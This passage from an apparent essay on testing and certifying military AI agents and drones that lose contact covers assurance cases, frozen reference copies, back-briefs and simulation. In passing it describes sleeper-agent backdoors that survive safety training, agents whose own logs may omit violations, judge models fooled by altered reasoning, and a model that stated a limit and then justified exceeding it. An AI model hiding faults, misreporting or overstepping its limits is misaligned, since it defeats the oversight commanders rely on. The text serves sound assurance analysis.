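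Engineers can also replay a machine's failure. They can restore its memory to what it was before the error, change one fact and see whether the error recurs, as Anthropic did with the Claude incidents. A court martial has to rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. Once engineers find the fault, the army can correct it in every copy of the machine, whereas retraining one officer doesn't change how other officers act.

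These advantages have limits. A correction may cause a new fault elsewhere, so the army has to repeat the tests. Nichols retests his own models after removing their built-in refusals, because the procedure is "not surgical". Some faults may also stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. He cites Anthropic's "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviour that survived safety training. An officer may also hide disloyalty through years of exercises, but if he defects the army loses one officer, whereas a hidden fault in a model would be present in every copy.

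Logs are also less useful when a machine has lost contact. If the enemy shoots down a drone, its log may be lost too. If the drone returns, investigators should rely on a log made by separate software, because the AI agent's own account may leave out a violation.

### The August 2026 proposals for testing command agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence such testing can justify. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and interviewed a dozen experts.

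Richard and colleagues analyse the problem as an assurance case, which needs a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. For the river drone, the claim might be that it will bring a warning home when jammed, and the evidence might be 3,000 simulated flights. The argument would then be the reasons for thinking those flights are enough like the real night to count as evidence. Richard and colleagues find that this argument is the weakest part of testing AI agents, because standard methods rely on eight assumptions that agents undermine.

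An agent with a memory can change without any new software, which undermines the assumption that test evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system. In one invented case, an agent that tracks ships passes its own guesses to the next watch along with the real observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. The software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

Testing also assumes that the aim stays fixed. An agent may reorder its priorities because it has new intelligence or because it has misread the commander, and the new list can look the same in both cases. When the drone leaves the road for the ford, a tester who records only where it flew cannot tell whether it understood its purpose or was merely following moving vehicles.

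Parts that work separately may fail together, though testers also assume they won't. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe results 43 percent of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. They conclude that testers should attack the whole system, and test it again whenever an agent joins or leaves.

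They doubt that current methods can support a broad claim such as "this system is safe to command with". They think narrower claims may be within reach as the methods mature:

- The agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Makers of driverless cars already define the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself, but an enemy will try to push a drone outside its conditions, which weather does not do on purpose.
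- The steps the agent took were acceptable, as well as the result. Other models can help to grade the steps, but they are unreliable judges. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.
- Software checks dangerous actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out. This suits "do not fire without authorisation" much better than "do not let the enemy notice you".
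- The agent's behaviour varies between identical runs by no more than a measured amount. A commander needs this figure because the mission will happen only once.

One proposal for agents that change while in service is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified and feed it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the two begin to behave differently, the army can investigate and, if necessary, recertify the agent.

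The paper is more useful as a guide to what testers need to show than as evidence that they can show it. Richard and colleagues ran no tests, and many of the methods they list come from civilian research. They could see only public documents, so secret programmes may be further ahead. They also set aside whether human operators can supervise these systems effectively.

Their solution also has a weakness under jamming. Because tests before launch cannot settle everything, it gathers some of the evidence during service, when people monitor the agent and repeatedly decide whether to keep using it. When the link fails, headquarters can no longer compare the drone with its frozen copy. The drone could carry a copy on board, but it would need the computing power to run it and a rule for choosing between the two when they disagree.

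### Back-briefs by machines

A back-brief lets the commander check a machine's understanding before contact is lost. Hepworth and colleagues' ambulance confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints in its back-brief. This would reveal a wrong destination, but it did not expose the gap in the commander's instructions about detours.

A language model can fluently paraphrase almost any order, so a good summary is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than it was from Sherman. A good summary also may not predict what the model will do, since Claude Mythos 5 stated the right limit and then justified exceeding it.

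In a better back-brief, the staff would ask the drone what it would do in specific cases that its orders do not cover. They could then check its answers by running its own software through simulations of the night ahead, which they cannot do with a lieutenant. They might simulate 50 versions of the mission 20 times each, and show the commander the few in which the drone gave inconsistent answers or did something surprising. If it followed the armour to the ford in eleven runs and stayed over the road in nine, the commander would learn that the order was unclear in time to fix it.

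The staff would have to test the same model, memory and tools that the drone will carry, because a larger model at headquarters might interpret the order differently. They would also need a quick way to simulate the terrain. Unlike the back-briefs in Shattuck's study, simulations could show how the drone would respond when events make the plan unworkable, but only for the events somebody thought to include.

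### Whether tests predict what a machine does out of contact

The 0.1 percent limit from 3,000 simulations without a failure holds only if real missions resemble the simulations. Suppose 1 percent of missions involve something the testers left out, and the drone fails half of those. Those failures alone would bring the overall failure rate to 0.5 percent, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Another 3,000 simulations of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

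*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that AI models can fail without warning outside the conditions they were trained on. Jamming makes unfamiliar conditions more likely, because an enemy who cuts the link may also be using decoys to deceive the drone.

The evidence is mixed on whether good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record on one benchmark was a poor guide to its conduct in the security test, but the benefits of Anthropic's newer training extended to unfamiliar tests. None of these studies measured the same armed system first in trials and then on a mission without a communications link.

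Exercises are imperfect predictors for officers too, because lieutenants know when they are on an exercise and face no enemy fire. But armies have a long record of how officers behave when cut off, and they have no such record for machines. Records from Nichols's pilot units would help start one, as would rerunning Shattuck's exercise with officers and agents.

Until such records exist, a certificate should cover only what the tests covered. It should name the exact model and equipment, the kind of mission, whether the machine worked alone or in a team, and how long it went without contact. A drone that has passed only four-hour trials should have authority to act without contact for at most four hours, even if it has passed thousands of them. Testers should cut the link without notice, vary how long it stays down, and make the trials hard to tell apart from routine missions. In some trials,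 the right decision should be to do nothing.

Testing on this scale could justify considerable confidence in an unarmed drone that carries warnings home, since an army could fly it often and survive its mistakes. It would justify much less confidence in a drone that chooses whom to attack, because the army cannot rehearse the real decision, and any fault the trials missed would be present in every copy it sends.
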